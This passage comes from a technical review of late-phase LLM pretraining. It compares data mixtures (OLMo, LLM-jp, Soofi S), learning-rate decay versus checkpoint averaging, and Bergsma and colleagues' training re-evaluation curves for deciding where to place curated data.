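| 32B | 56.2 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 74.9 |

Averaging the weights accounts for a small part of the gains in the larger models. Walsh and colleagues compared the best single run with the average of three for six candidate mixtures, and report that averaging always matched or beat the single run. But in their results on the 200 GSM8K questions, averaging lowered the score for one mixture from 60.5 to 43.0. It raised the score by half a point to four points for four of the others and made no difference for the fifth.

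### The same data in other models

Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama (2025) tried Dolmino on models from another developer, the Japanese open-model project LLM-jp. The models had 1.3 and 7.7 billion parameters and had trained on 19.5 trillion tokens of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested late phases of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. For each length, one run lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, and another held it at its final pretraining value.

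GSM8K accuracy rose from 1.17% to 30.17% in the smaller model and from 14.86% to 59.06% in the larger one. Both final scores are from averages of several runs at a constant learning rate, with 300 billion late tokens for the smaller model and 50 billion for the larger. The best single runs reached 27.90% and 53.53%. Large gains from this data therefore do not depend on learning-rate decay. At 50 billion tokens, the larger model scored slightly higher without decay (51.25%) than with it (46.85%).

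Increasing the late data to 300 billion tokens lowered the larger model's GSM8K score to 17.74% with a constant learning rate and 34.04% with a decaying one, while its scores on the other eleven benchmarks changed by less than 2%. The constant rate still had the better average rank across all twelve benchmarks. One possible cause of the GSM8K drop is that the larger model overfitted the mathematics problems, since the mixture contained four copies of them. However, the smaller model did best with this same mixture. The best length and learning rate for a late phase seem to depend on the model.

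### OLMo 3 adds code and reasoning traces

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its next models, describes the same overall plan. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion. Both then went through a late phase of 100 billion tokens, followed by a stage on long documents.

Ai2 divided its data between the phases mainly by source size. It used a source in pretraining only if the source was large enough to matter among trillions of tokens, and it saved small, valuable sources for the late phase. It also saved question-and-answer pairs and chats for that phase, partly because they have an outsized effect on test scores and would have hidden the effects of other data in its experiments.

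They also improved the microanneal. In the standard version, one run trains on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source combined with 5 billion of web text, and a second run trains on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both runs have the same length and kind of decay, so the difference between them comes from the data. One pair of runs tested synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions that include checking and backtracking. Compared with web text alone, the traces raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7.

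For mathematics, Ai2 tested 25 data sources in more than 80 microanneals and reported gains relative to the checkpoint before each run. The gains therefore include any improvement from the learning-rate decay.

| Mathematics source | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's Dolmino mathematics | 10.4 | 38.2 |
| New problems modelled on the MATH training set | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Mathematical web pages rewritten by a language model (CraneMath) | 18.5 | 27.4 |
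| A second set of rewritten web pages (MegaMatt) | 8.0 | 13.0 |

Ai2 built the Dolmino math data to raise GSM8K scores. The data had by far the largest effect on GSM8K but only the third largest on MATH, so a large GSM8K gain may depend a good deal on how closely the data resembles the test.

The main new code source is CraneCode. Ai2 took Python files from public repositories, discarded those that had syntax errors or did poorly on an automatic style check, and used a language model to improve first the style and then the code. A microanneal with 5 billion tokens of CraneCode raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points, and one with 12.5 billion raised it by 13.5. The other code source contains ordinary files that score well for educational value. Half of them are rearranged so that the model has to fill in a section that was moved.

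Ai2 tested candidate mixtures in five rounds of full 100-billion-token trials before choosing the final one. Between the first and last rounds, the average mathematics score rose from 47.4 to 57.1 and the code score from 23.4 to 27.7, even though the last round was the first in which Ai2 removed text that matched benchmark questions.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how another team reused this mixture. The team trained three variants of its model on slightly different versions of the mixture, each with a linear decay, and averaged them. The average did better than any single variant.

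### A longer late phase in a German-English model

The late phase can also be far longer. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents Soofi S, which uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. Its late phase used 6.58 trillion of its 26.68 trillion tokens, more than OLMo 3's entire pretraining.

The learning rate stayed at 10⁻³ for the first 20 trillion tokens, then fell to 10⁻⁵ over 5 trillion. The team held it there for another 1.58 trillion tokens. A final decay to zero over 0.3 trillion tokens brought no clear improvement, so the team discarded it. Averaging checkpoints did not clearly help either, unlike in most of Ai2's tests.

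The table compares the three late mixtures, in percent of tokens.

| Type of data | OLMo 2 (7B) | OLMo 3 | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 47 | 27 | 36 |
| Academic and encyclopedic text | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 21 | 19 | 5 |
| Code | almost none | 20 | 16 |
| Questions and answers | 2.5 | 14 | not separate |
| Instruction data | 17 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Reasoning data | none | 8 | 12 |
| German | none | none | 15 |

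The data mix for Soofi S changed much less between phases than the mixes for the OLMo models did. Mathematics fell from 6.0% of the data in the first phase to 5.2% in the second, and code rose only from 14.6% to 16.4%. The main changes were that English web text fell from 50.3% to 36.4%, the share of German doubled, and the share of instruction data more than doubled.

Even so, HumanEval scores rose by 18.3 points during the late phase. A slightly larger share of code can hardly explain the gain. The falling learning rate, cleaner code, extra instruction data and roughly a trillion more tokens of code may all have contributed. Droste and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in loss at the start of this phase to the change of data, but the learning rate began to fall at the same time. Their results on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, don't help identify the cause, because the late mixture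 contained paraphrased GPQA questions.

### What before-and-after scores leave out

*Olmo 3* reports stage-by-stage scores for several open models under a single protocol. The mathematics score averages GSM8K, its variant GSM-Symbolic, and MATH, and the code score averages seven programming tests. In the table, the late phase includes all tokens from the repeated runs that Ai2 averaged. The scores for the OLMo 3 models are from before the long-document stage.

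| Model | Late tokens | Share of run | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 150 billion | 4% | 12.7 → 41.7 | 7.1 → 10.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 600 billion | 8% | 33.2 → 53.9 | 16.0 → 20.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100 billion | 2% | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 200 billion | 4% | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 |
| Marin 32B | 1.1 trillion | 17% | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 |
| K2 V2 70B | 2.7 trillion | 18% | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 |
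| Apertus 70B | 3 trillion | 20% | 34.2 → 40.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 |

A longer late phase did not bring larger gains. Apertus gained 6.4 points in mathematics from 3 trillion tokens, while the smaller OLMo 3 model gained 36.3 from 100 billion. The content of the mixture seems to matter more. Code scores rose by 3 to 5 points in OLMo 2, whose late mixture had almost no code, and by 10 to 12 in OLMo 3, whose mixture was one fifth code. OLMo 3 lost some of its mathematics gain during the long-document stage, when the score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 in the smaller model and from 69.7 to 61.4 in the larger one, although two thirds of that stage's data came from the late mixture.

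The "before" scores are a poor baseline because noise from the high learning rate lowers them. When Ai2 monitored the larger OLMo 3 model, it averaged the weights of four nearby checkpoints to reduce this noise, because lowering the rate to zero at regular intervals just to test the model would have taken too much compute.

Walsh and colleagues ran the late phase from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on several 50-billion-token mixtures, including a control of ordinary pretraining data, to separate the effect of the data from that of the learning-rate decay.

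| Data for the last 50 billion tokens | Multiple-choice average | MMLU | GSM8K (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late phase | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary pretraining data | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web text, code and reference works | 75.2 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web text and instruction data | 74.2 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web text and mathematics | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Better web text, mathematics and instruction data | 75.7 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

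The decay and the additional ordinary text account for 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on the multiple-choice average, but for none of the gain on GSM8K. The GSM8K score rose only when the mixture contained instruction data or a large share of mathematics. Instruction data alone raised it by 17.5 points without any dedicated mathematics source, which also suggests that part of the gain comes from learning the form of an answer.

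Ai2 ran a similar comparison for OLMo 3, with two skewed mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. The run without mathematics, code and reasoning traces had an average mathematics score of 27.5 and a code score of 11.9. The run without question-and-answer and instruction data scored 60.8 and 35.6, but did worse on knowledge and reading tests. Both late phases were the same length, so the differences come from the choice of data.

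These controls don't test whether the timing of the data matters. To test that, Ai2 would have had to spread the same 10 billion tokens of mathematics over all of OLMo 2's training, at about 0.3% of every batch, and then apply the same decay. Ai2 saves small sources for the late phase on the assumption that a share that low would have little effect. Feng and colleagues did spread the data evenly in their random-order baseline, and their results suggest that timing matters for word problems, though the choice of data mattered more in their study.

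## The case that learning-rate decay wastes late data

Most of the recipes above lower the learning rate while the model trains on its best data. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that this loses much of the benefit of saving that data for the end. Each update is the learning rate times a batch gradient, which combines a signal (the true gradient) with noise. Developers decay the learning rate to shrink the noise, but this shrinks the signal by the same factor. The learning rate therefore acts as a weight on each example, and a decaying schedule gives the smallest weights to the last data.

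### The weight of the last tenth

Suppose curated mathematics and code fill the last 10% of training steps. The table shows how much of the learning rate, summed over all steps and ignoring warmup, falls on the curated data.

| Learning-rate schedule | Share of the summed rate in the last 10% of steps |
|---|---|
| Constant | 10% |
| Constant, then a straight line to a third of the peak over the last 10% | 6.9% |
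| Constant, then a straight line to zero over the last 10% | 5.3% |
| Constant, then 1 − √u decay to zero over the last 10% | 3.6% |
| Straight line to zero over the whole run | 1% |
| Cosine to zero over the whole run | 0.16% |

A WSD schedule roughly halves the weight of the curated data, and a full cosine schedule cuts it by a factor of about 60.

The sum is only a rough guide. It works for directions in which successive gradients agree, such as along the floor of the river valley, where progress adds up. Across the valley, each step partly overwrites earlier ones, so late batches affect the final model more than their share of the sum suggests. Bergsma et al. and *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* both found that, under some decaying schedules, the batches the final model fits best are those it saw somewhat before the end of training.

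### Sorted data under three schedules

To test the argument, Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text for about 14,300 steps. A small classifier scored each document by how closely it resembled instruction data and popular posts on a forum where people explain things in simple terms. The models saw the documents in random order, in ascending order of score, or in descending order. All the runs used the same documents, so any difference between orders under the same schedule comes from where the documents were placed. The peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻³, and the decaying schedules ended at 10⁻⁵.

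With a constant learning rate, ascending order gave a much lower validation loss than random order. With WSD the advantage mostly disappeared, and with a cosine schedule it shrank further. Luo and colleagues then found that a longer WSD decay or a lower final learning rate made the advantage smaller.

The validation set favours ascending order because it consists of the 100,000 highest-scoring documents from a held-out part of the corpus, and a model that trains last on high-scoring text should predict such text well. The benchmark scores are a more independent check. The "core" score below averages four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, the easy and challenge sets of ARC (grade-school science questions) and CommonsenseQA. The core scores for a constant rate without averaging are calculated from the published scores on these tests.

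| Schedule | Random order | Ascending order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 44.31 | 45.25 | +0.94 |
| WSD | 46.21 | 45.45 | −0.76 |
| Constant, last checkpoint | 41.54 | 45.45 | +3.91 |
| Constant, exponential average of checkpoints | 45.29 | 46.95 | +1.66 |
| Constant, equal average of checkpoints | 45.28 | 47.02 | +1.74 |

Ascending order helped most under a constant rate, as the implicit-weight argument predicts. It should have helped least under cosine decay, which gives the last data far less weight than WSD does, but it gained 0.94 points under cosine and lost 0.76 under WSD. In the Index experiments, Li and colleagues found the reverse, as the argument predicts, although they changed the data mixture as well as its timing.

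Much of this disagreement may be noise. The core score fell 0.76 points because accuracy on the ARC challenge set fell from 42.14% to 38.80%, a difference of ten questions out of 299. Without that drop, the core score would have risen slightly. ARC also accounts for most of the 1.66-point gain under a constant rate with averaging, a difference of about 24 questions across its two sets.

MMLU has by far the most questions of the four tests and should be the least noisy. On MMLU, ascending order added 0.81 points under WSD and 0.78 under a constant rate with averaging, so by that measure WSD did not waste late data.

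Descending order, which puts the best documents first, lowered the average score on eight benchmarks by 2.0 points under a constant learning rate and by 1.5 under cosine decay. The smaller drop under cosine supports the claim that decay narrows the differences between orders. Both drops also suggest that the classifier's scores track something useful. An earlier study, which Luo and colleagues discuss, used a different quality score and found small gains from both ascending and descending order.

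### Folding the data

Some researchers had already noticed that simply sorting the data gives disappointing results, and proposed "folding" it instead. This method divides the corpus into several parts, usually three, and sorts each part from low to high score. The model then trains on high-scoring documents at the end of each part, including some while the learning rate is still high.

If learning-rate decay is why a simple sort does poorly, folding should help only when the rate decays. The validation loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter models followed this pattern. Under cosine decay, folding beat the simple sort but did worse than random order. The simple sort was best under a constant rate.

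A second test used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and two peak learning rates. At a peak of 10⁻⁴, the average benchmark score was 38.75 for random order, 38.99 for a simple sort and 39.22 for folding. At 3 × 10⁻³, the scores were 45.13, 45.20 and 44.77. Luo and colleagues conclude that folding may only make up for a poorly chosen learning rate. At each rate, the orders differ by less than half a point, which is too little to rank them. Raising the peak rate added about six points for every order. A study that tests data orders at a badly chosen rate can therefore find gains that would disappear at a better one.

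### A milder decay

If a steep decay wastes late data and skipping decay leaves too much noise, a moderate decay may work best. Luo and colleagues kept the WSD shape and varied the final learning rate from 10⁻⁵ up to the peak. The best final rate was near the bottom of that range for random order and about 10⁻³, a third of the peak, for ascending order. The tuned ascending run beat the tuned random one.

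They found that the mild decay worked best with checkpoint averaging, which also made the result less sensitive to the exact final rate. They reported a 1.64% gain for this combination over random order with a standard decay.

They also give a small mathematical model in which the length of the decay can be calculated. The model has two weights, whose ideal values are zero, and it trains once on each of M examples. In the first coordinate, the examples lie at evenly spaced distances from the ideal, from zero to R, and the nearest examples are the best. The second coordinate is pure noise between −R and R. In ascending order of quality, the farthest examples come first.

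Suppose the learning rate stays constant and then decays in inverse proportion to the step count over the last T₀ steps. The final weights are then close to a plain average of the last T₀ examples, and the expected loss, leaving out constant factors, is

$$R^2\left(\frac{T_0^2}{M^2} + \frac{1}{T_0}\right)$$

The first term is the error from averaging in examples that are farther from the ideal, and the second is the remaining noise. If the decay always takes the last tenth of the run, the first term doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. The sum is smallest when T₀ is proportional to M^(2/3), and the loss then falls with longer runs. If the constants are ignored, T₀ would be about 590 steps, or 4%, of a 14,300-step run, and 1% of a million-step run. On this account, longer runs should devote a smaller share of their steps to the decay.

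However, this conclusion follows partly from how the model is set up. Its early examples pull the weights toward the wrong values, so training in random order cannot reach the ideal under any schedule. Ordinary web pages differ because they teach grammar and facts that the finished language model still needs.

The advice to end at a third of the peak may not carry over to other runs either. A third of this peak is 10⁻³, more than three times the peak rate of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a broader web corpus that no classifier had filtered, ascending order with the milder decay and averaging scored 39.86 on the core tests. A constant rate with averaging scored 41.60, and random order with standard WSD scored 39.73.

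### Averaging checkpoints in place of decay

A developer can keep the learning rate constant instead of lowering it, save checkpoints at regular intervals and average the weights of the last few. Averaging partly cancels the noise in the individual checkpoints. Luo and colleagues combine ascending order, a constant rate and averaging in a method they call Curriculum Model Averaging.

Averaging and decay are closely related, as Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, showed with a short derivation. Let θ_n be a starting checkpoint, let u_i be the update between one saved checkpoint and the next, and let c_j be the weight of checkpoint j in the average, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

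$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\,\theta_{n+j} = \theta_n - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j$$

Averaging checkpoints gives later updates less weight, because only the checkpoints saved after an update contain it. If a developer averages four checkpoints equally, the updates leading to the first one count in full, and those leading to the next three count for 75%, 50% and 25%. Linear learning-rate decay would scale the updates in about the same way. The same calculation in reverse gives the checkpoint weights that imitate any falling schedule.

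This complicates the idea that averaging keeps late data from being wasted. If the averaged checkpoints span the whole late phase, the final model gives the last examples about the same reduced weight as a decay would. Averaging could still do better in two ways. The run continues at the full learning rate, so the model computes each new gradient from a point further along. A developer can also average over a short window at the very end, which leaves most of the curated data at full weight. In the mathematical model above, averaging and decaying over the last M^(2/3) steps reduce the loss equally fast.

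Luo and colleagues compared three averages over the last six checkpoints, all with ascending order. One used weights that imitate a WSD decay, with 42% on the oldest checkpoint and 5% on the newest. It had the lowest core score, 46.49, against 47.02 for equal weights and 46.95 for an exponential average. This fits the argument that learning-rate decay wastes late data, though the gaps are small.

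The exponential average is hard to interpret because the two formulas printed for it give different weights. At the stated setting of 0.2, one gives the newest checkpoint 80% of the weight, while the other gives it 20% and the oldest 33%. Equal weights performed just as well and avoid this ambiguity.

### A two-phase run

The late phase of pretraining normally switches to a different data source, unlike training on the sorted corpus. To imitate this switch more closely, Luo and colleagues trained first on 29 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, then on 5 billion from the filtered corpus, which is roughly the top tenth of its source by classifier score. In the WSD runs, the learning rate decayed to 10⁻⁵ during the second phase. They compared these with constant-rate runs, for which they took an exponential average of the last checkpoints. The table gives core scores.

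| Order of the documents | WSD | Constant rate with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random within both phases | 41.61 | 41.60 |
| Random in the first phase, ascending in the second | 41.66 | 41.30 |
| Ascending within both phases | 41.88 | 43.61 |
| All 34 billion tokens sorted together | 42.73 | 43.82 |

The top row is closest to what developers do, and in that setup replacing the decay with a constant rate and averaging made no difference. If the decay had been wasting the 5 billion better tokens, the constant rate should have scored higher.

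The higher learning rate may still have helped slightly, even though averaging only matched WSD in the two-phase run. On the single filtered corpus, with random order, averaging scored 0.92 points below WSD, so it seems to remove noise less well. It may have closed that gap in the two-phase run because the higher rate let the model learn more from the second phase. This inference relies on comparing two different corpora.

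The clear gains appeared only when the 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text were also in ascending order of quality. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model then forgets the worst pages, which it saw earliest. Sorting trillions of tokens end to end is often impractical, but sorting within each phase gave nearly the same result. Many developers already have the quality scores because they use them to filter their data.

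Sorting by a second quality score, which rates documents by their likely usefulness for later tasks, gave weaker support. With documents in ascending order, averaging and a mild decay together raised the core score from 43.40 under plain WSD to 45.90. This was still below the 46.21 that random order with WSD had reached on the filtered corpus. Luo and colleagues think sorting fell short because they had filtered the corpus with one score and sorted it with another.

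### Mathematics, code and larger models

The eight benchmarks in these experiments test knowledge, common sense and short inferences, and none requires multi-step mathematics or code. The models score only a little above guessing on MMLU. The late data was also just better web text, without the mathematics, code and worked solutions that fill most late mixtures. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether decay holds back reasoning. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* provides more direct evidence. It reports that, with a constant learning rate, mathematics data worked best at the very end of training.

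Tian and colleagues at Ant Group ran a larger comparison that includes mathematics and code. Their model has 16.3 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1.4 billion for each token, and it had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. From that checkpoint, they trained two versions on the same 400 billion tokens of curated data, whose contents they do not list. One run lowered the learning rate. The other kept it constant, saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and averaged the most recent ones.

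| Test | Decay | Constant rate, equal average |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| MATH | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Average of 11 mathematics tests | 57.5 | 58.8 |
| HumanEval | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| MBPP | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Average of 8 code tests | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| MMLU | 70.7 | 72.2 |

Averaging scored about a point higher in both subjects. The comparison somewhat favors averaging, because Tian and colleagues reported the best-scoring checkpoint from each method. Averaging gave them many more candidates to choose from, one for each number of checkpoints they tried averaging.

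They also compared averaging with decay on ordinary pretraining data, at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, with decay runs of 100 billion tokens. The averaged models only matched the decayed ones. Averaging therefore beat decay more clearly when the late data was curated, as we would expect from Luo and colleagues' argument. But the curated runs were also four times as long, which may account for part of the difference.

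Other groups found that decaying the learning rate and averaging checkpoints from a constant-rate run work about equally well when the data does not change. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a team at ByteDance took a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 250 billion, once with decay and once at a constant rate. The averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate run performed much better than the decayed model at first and comparably later. In *Anytime Pretraining*, constant rates with averaging reached about the same final loss as well-tuned cosine schedules over a wide range of compute.

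The length of the decay also mattered when NVIDIA compared averaging with learning-rate decay on a 30-billion-parameter model for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Averaging beat decay when it imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens, but showed no improvement at 1 or 1.5 trillion. If long decays waste more data, Luo and colleagues would expect averaging to help more with longer decays, although NVIDIA's tests did not isolate the effect of a change in the data.

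The GSM8K results from other late phases are inconclusive. Eguchi and colleagues' larger model scored higher with a constant learning rate than with decay when the late phase had 50 billion tokens, but lower when it had 300 billion. OLMo 2's gain from a higher peak rate was measured in only one pair of runs.

Developers of very large models still decay the learning rate over their curated data. NVIDIA trained the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens. For the last quarter, it switched to a mixture with less web text and more text from PDF documents, while the learning rate fell along the 1 − √u curve to 1% of its peak. By the arithmetic above, that quarter of the tokens received about a tenth of the summed learning rate. NVIDIA then started training on long documents from a checkpoint averaged over 500 billion tokens.

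The timing of that decay had a practical cause that the implicit-weight argument leaves out. The loss diverged at about 16 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was still at its peak. NVIDIA went back to the checkpoint at 15 trillion and found that starting the decay immediately reduced the problem. It then shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

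## Which training steps leave the most trace in the final model

Luo and colleagues use the learning rate to estimate how much each example counts. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* instead measures it. Shane Bergsma, Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness of the AI chip company Cerebras take a finished model, freeze its weights and run it over its own training batches in their original order. They call the plot of loss against position in the run the training re-evaluation curve:

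$$L_{\text{re}}(t) = L(B_t;\,\theta_T)$$

The curve plots the loss of the final weights θ_T on B_t, the batch from step t. All the batches come from the same mixture, so differences along the curve come from a batch's position in training rather than the difficulty of its text. The loss on early batches is about as high as on text the model has never seen. It then dips for the batches the model retained best, and often rises again toward the end.

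An ordinary training curve shows the loss on each batch when the model first sees it, while a re-evaluation curve shows the final model's loss on the same batch, so the two can move in opposite directions. In one run, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The ordinary loss dropped sharply, as it usually does after such a cut, but the re-evaluation curve rose because the model retained little from the later batches.

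### How AdamW weights each update

Position matters partly because of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The AdamW optimiser computes

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t$$

where η_t is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay, and u_t the recent average gradient divided by its typical size. If x_t stands for −u_t/λ, the same equation reads

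$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\,x_t$$

This is a moving average. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − η_tλ of the old weights and mixes in a fraction η_tλ of something new. Applying the equation repeatedly, from the last step back to the first, gives the final weights as a weighted average of all the updates:

$$\theta_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} c_i\,x_i, \qquad c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

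The first part of c_i is the update's initial size, and the product is the fraction left after the shrinking at every later step. Late updates shrink over fewer steps, but they also start out smaller when the learning rate is falling. The random starting weights also keep a small share, under 1% in the runs below.

Without weight decay, old updates do not shrink, so the product equals 1 and c_i is proportional to the learning rate alone. Luo and colleagues weight each example this way, so their argument describes this limiting case.

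The table applies the formula to the three schedules that Bergsma, Dey and Hestness used in their main experiment. Each run had about 48,000 steps, with warmup over the first tenth, and ηλ was about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the peak learning rate. The figures are percentages of the total weight.

| Part of the run | Sudden drop to 1% of the peak at the 70% mark | Straight line to a tenth of the peak | Straight line to zero |
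|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| Sixth tenth | 23 | 13 | 16 |
| Seventh tenth | 61 | 17 | 19 |
| Eighth tenth | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Ninth tenth | 1 | 19 | 14 |
| Last tenth | 1 | 14 | 5 |

Under the sudden drop, the last 30% of the steps contribute only about 3% of the final weights.

How far back the average reaches depends on one ratio, the AdamW timescale:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T} = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

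where B is the batch size and D the total number of training tokens. It is roughly the share of the run over which the optimiser averages, and it was about 0.1 in the runs above. In tests on a 610-million-parameter model, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the batch size one at a time, each over a 16-fold range. Runs with the same τ had curves of nearly the same shape, whichever setting produced it. A larger τ moved the dip earlier. AdamW's momentum settings, which control how it smooths gradients from step to step, had almost no effect on the shape. Two teams with identical learning-rate schedules can therefore have different best positions for their data if they use different weight decay.

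### Why old updates lose their value

The weights c_i alone predict the wrong location for the dip. Under linear decay to zero, they peak about 70% of the way through the run, but the measured curve is lowest in the last tenth.

The likely reason is that each update corrects the model as it was at that step. By the end of training the weights have changed, and the same correction may no longer reduce the loss on the batch it came from, or may even increase it. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness illustrate this with a simple model in which the loss on each batch is a parabola whose lowest point drifts during training. How well the finished model fits a batch then depends on the weight of its update and on how far the lowest point has moved since. The lowest point drifts faster with higher learning rates and steeper curvature.

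They add this effect as a power of s, the fraction of the run completed:

$$\hat{L}_{\text{re}}(s) = 1 - c(s)^{1/2}\,s^{m}$$

A value of 1 corresponds to a batch that left no trace, and lower values to better retention. The exponent m sets how quickly old updates lose their value. On models of 111 million parameters, they found that it followed

$$m \approx 1.4\,P^{\,0.164}\,\tau^{-0.450}$$

where P is the number of training tokens per parameter. For the runs in the table, m comes to about 8. The factor s⁸ is 0.4% halfway through the run and 43% at the 90% mark, so it almost wipes out the first half. With this correction, the predicted low point under linear decay to zero moves from the 70% mark to about the 94% mark.

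The formula was fitted only on the smallest models, but the curves it predicted for models of 266 million to 3.3 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.975 or higher with the measured curves. With a single fixed m, the correlation fell to 0.84 for the 610-million-parameter models.

A more direct test compared two 3.9-billion-parameter models trained on the same 18 billion tokens with the same learning rates and weight decay, so c_i was the same for both. One started from random weights and the other from a model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's curve closely followed c_i, since its weights no longer had far to move. The randomly initialized model retained little except what it trained on near the end.

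The exponent has to suit the learning-rate schedule. With m = 8, the formula predicts that the low point for the sudden drop comes at the very end of the run, but the measured low point came just before the drop. Drift explains the difference, because the weights barely move after the drop and the model therefore still fits the batches from the last updates before it. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness report that a formula fitted on linear decay still gave a correlation of 0.94 on cosine runs, and 0.98 once they refitted it.

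### The placement test

The curve shows what a model retains of ordinary text. To test whether it also shows where to put better text, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness trained new 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, with no repetition. Of these tokens, 45 billion came from a general blend of web pages, books, papers and encyclopedia articles, with no GitHub code. The other 5 billion came from a "code blend" that was 30% GitHub code and 5% Stack Exchange text, with the rest much like the general blend. For each of the three schedules, they trained ten models, each of which was trained on the code blend in a different tenth of the run. They scored the models by their loss on held-out text from the code blend.

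Under all three schedules, the best slot was the tenth where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. With the sudden drop in learning rate, this was the tenth just before the drop, even though the ordinary loss was falling after it. This is evidence against Hu and colleagues' assumption that the best data belongs where the loss falls fastest, although the drop was far more abrupt than MiniCPM's decay.

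With linear decay to zero, the best place for the code was the last tenth, which favours the usual practice. The result also counts against a simple version of the argument that decay wastes late data, because the last tenth receives only about 1% of the summed learning rate under this schedule and 5% of the averaging weight in the table. The curve turns upward in the last steps as the rate nears zero, so Bergsma, Dey and Hestness expect a block much smaller than 5 billion tokens to do best slightly before the end.

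For comparison, other models had the code blend spread evenly over the whole run. All 30 models with a block of code beat a model trained only on the general blend, but under each schedule only the best of the ten slots beat even mixing. A developer who chose any other slot would have done as well or better by mixing the code in evenly.

The differences were modest. Each chart of code loss covers a range 0.12 to 0.14 wide, for losses of about 2.3. The chart for linear decay to zero runs from 2.16 to 2.28, and the one for the sudden drop runs from 2.26 to 2.38. The choice of schedule thus shifted the loss about as much as the choice of slot did.

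The best position for code was the low point of the curve, but placing the code blend there also raised loss on held-out general text more than placing it in any other slot. The final model can retain only a limited amount, and code in that position displaces general text that the model would have retained well. Keeping some general text in the late mixture limits this increase in loss, but the test used solid blocks of the code blend and did not measure by how much.

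Dai and colleagues also gained from putting their best documents last, but not from putting them first. They suggest that using the best documents early leaves only poorer ones for the end. The learning-rate schedule can reverse this result, however. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mentions early experiments with a cosine schedule in which keeping the target data for the end did worse than spreading it evenly. This fits the very small weight that a cosine schedule gives the last data. According to the theoretical analysis in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026), good data belongs at the end when the batch size is constant, but one schedule of growing batches makes every position equally good.

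### Continuing a finished model

The largest test used the 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens as the learning rate fell to zero. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness raised the rate and trained for another 18 billion tokens, or 3,303 steps, letting it fall to zero again. They inserted 234 steps of a mathematics blend, about 1.3 billion tokens, into this continuation. OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, made up 28% of the blend, compared with 2% of the ordinary mixture.

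One experiment compared two positions for the data: a little past the middle, near the low point of the curve, and the very end. At peak learning rates of 1%, 3% and 10% of the original peak, the middle position gave a lower loss on held-out OpenWebMath text. At the highest rate, though, even the model with data in the middle position ended up worse than the starting model.

All the losses lie between about 1.784 and 1.794. That 0.01 gap is a 1% change in perplexity, so moving the data can yield only a very small gain, partly because the mathematics blend made up only 0.14% of the model's training steps. The agreement across three learning rates makes chance a less likely explanation, but the test cannot show that a user would notice any difference.

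The team also tried placing the mathematics about 97% of the way through the original run, where the formula predicted the low point. This matched the best result from the continuation without the extra training or a search for a new learning rate.

### Llama 3's test with GSM8K and MATH

The curve may also explain a puzzling result from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a late phase of training on the GSM8K and MATH training sets raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on GSM8K's validation problems and 6.4% on MATH's. The improvements were negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model.

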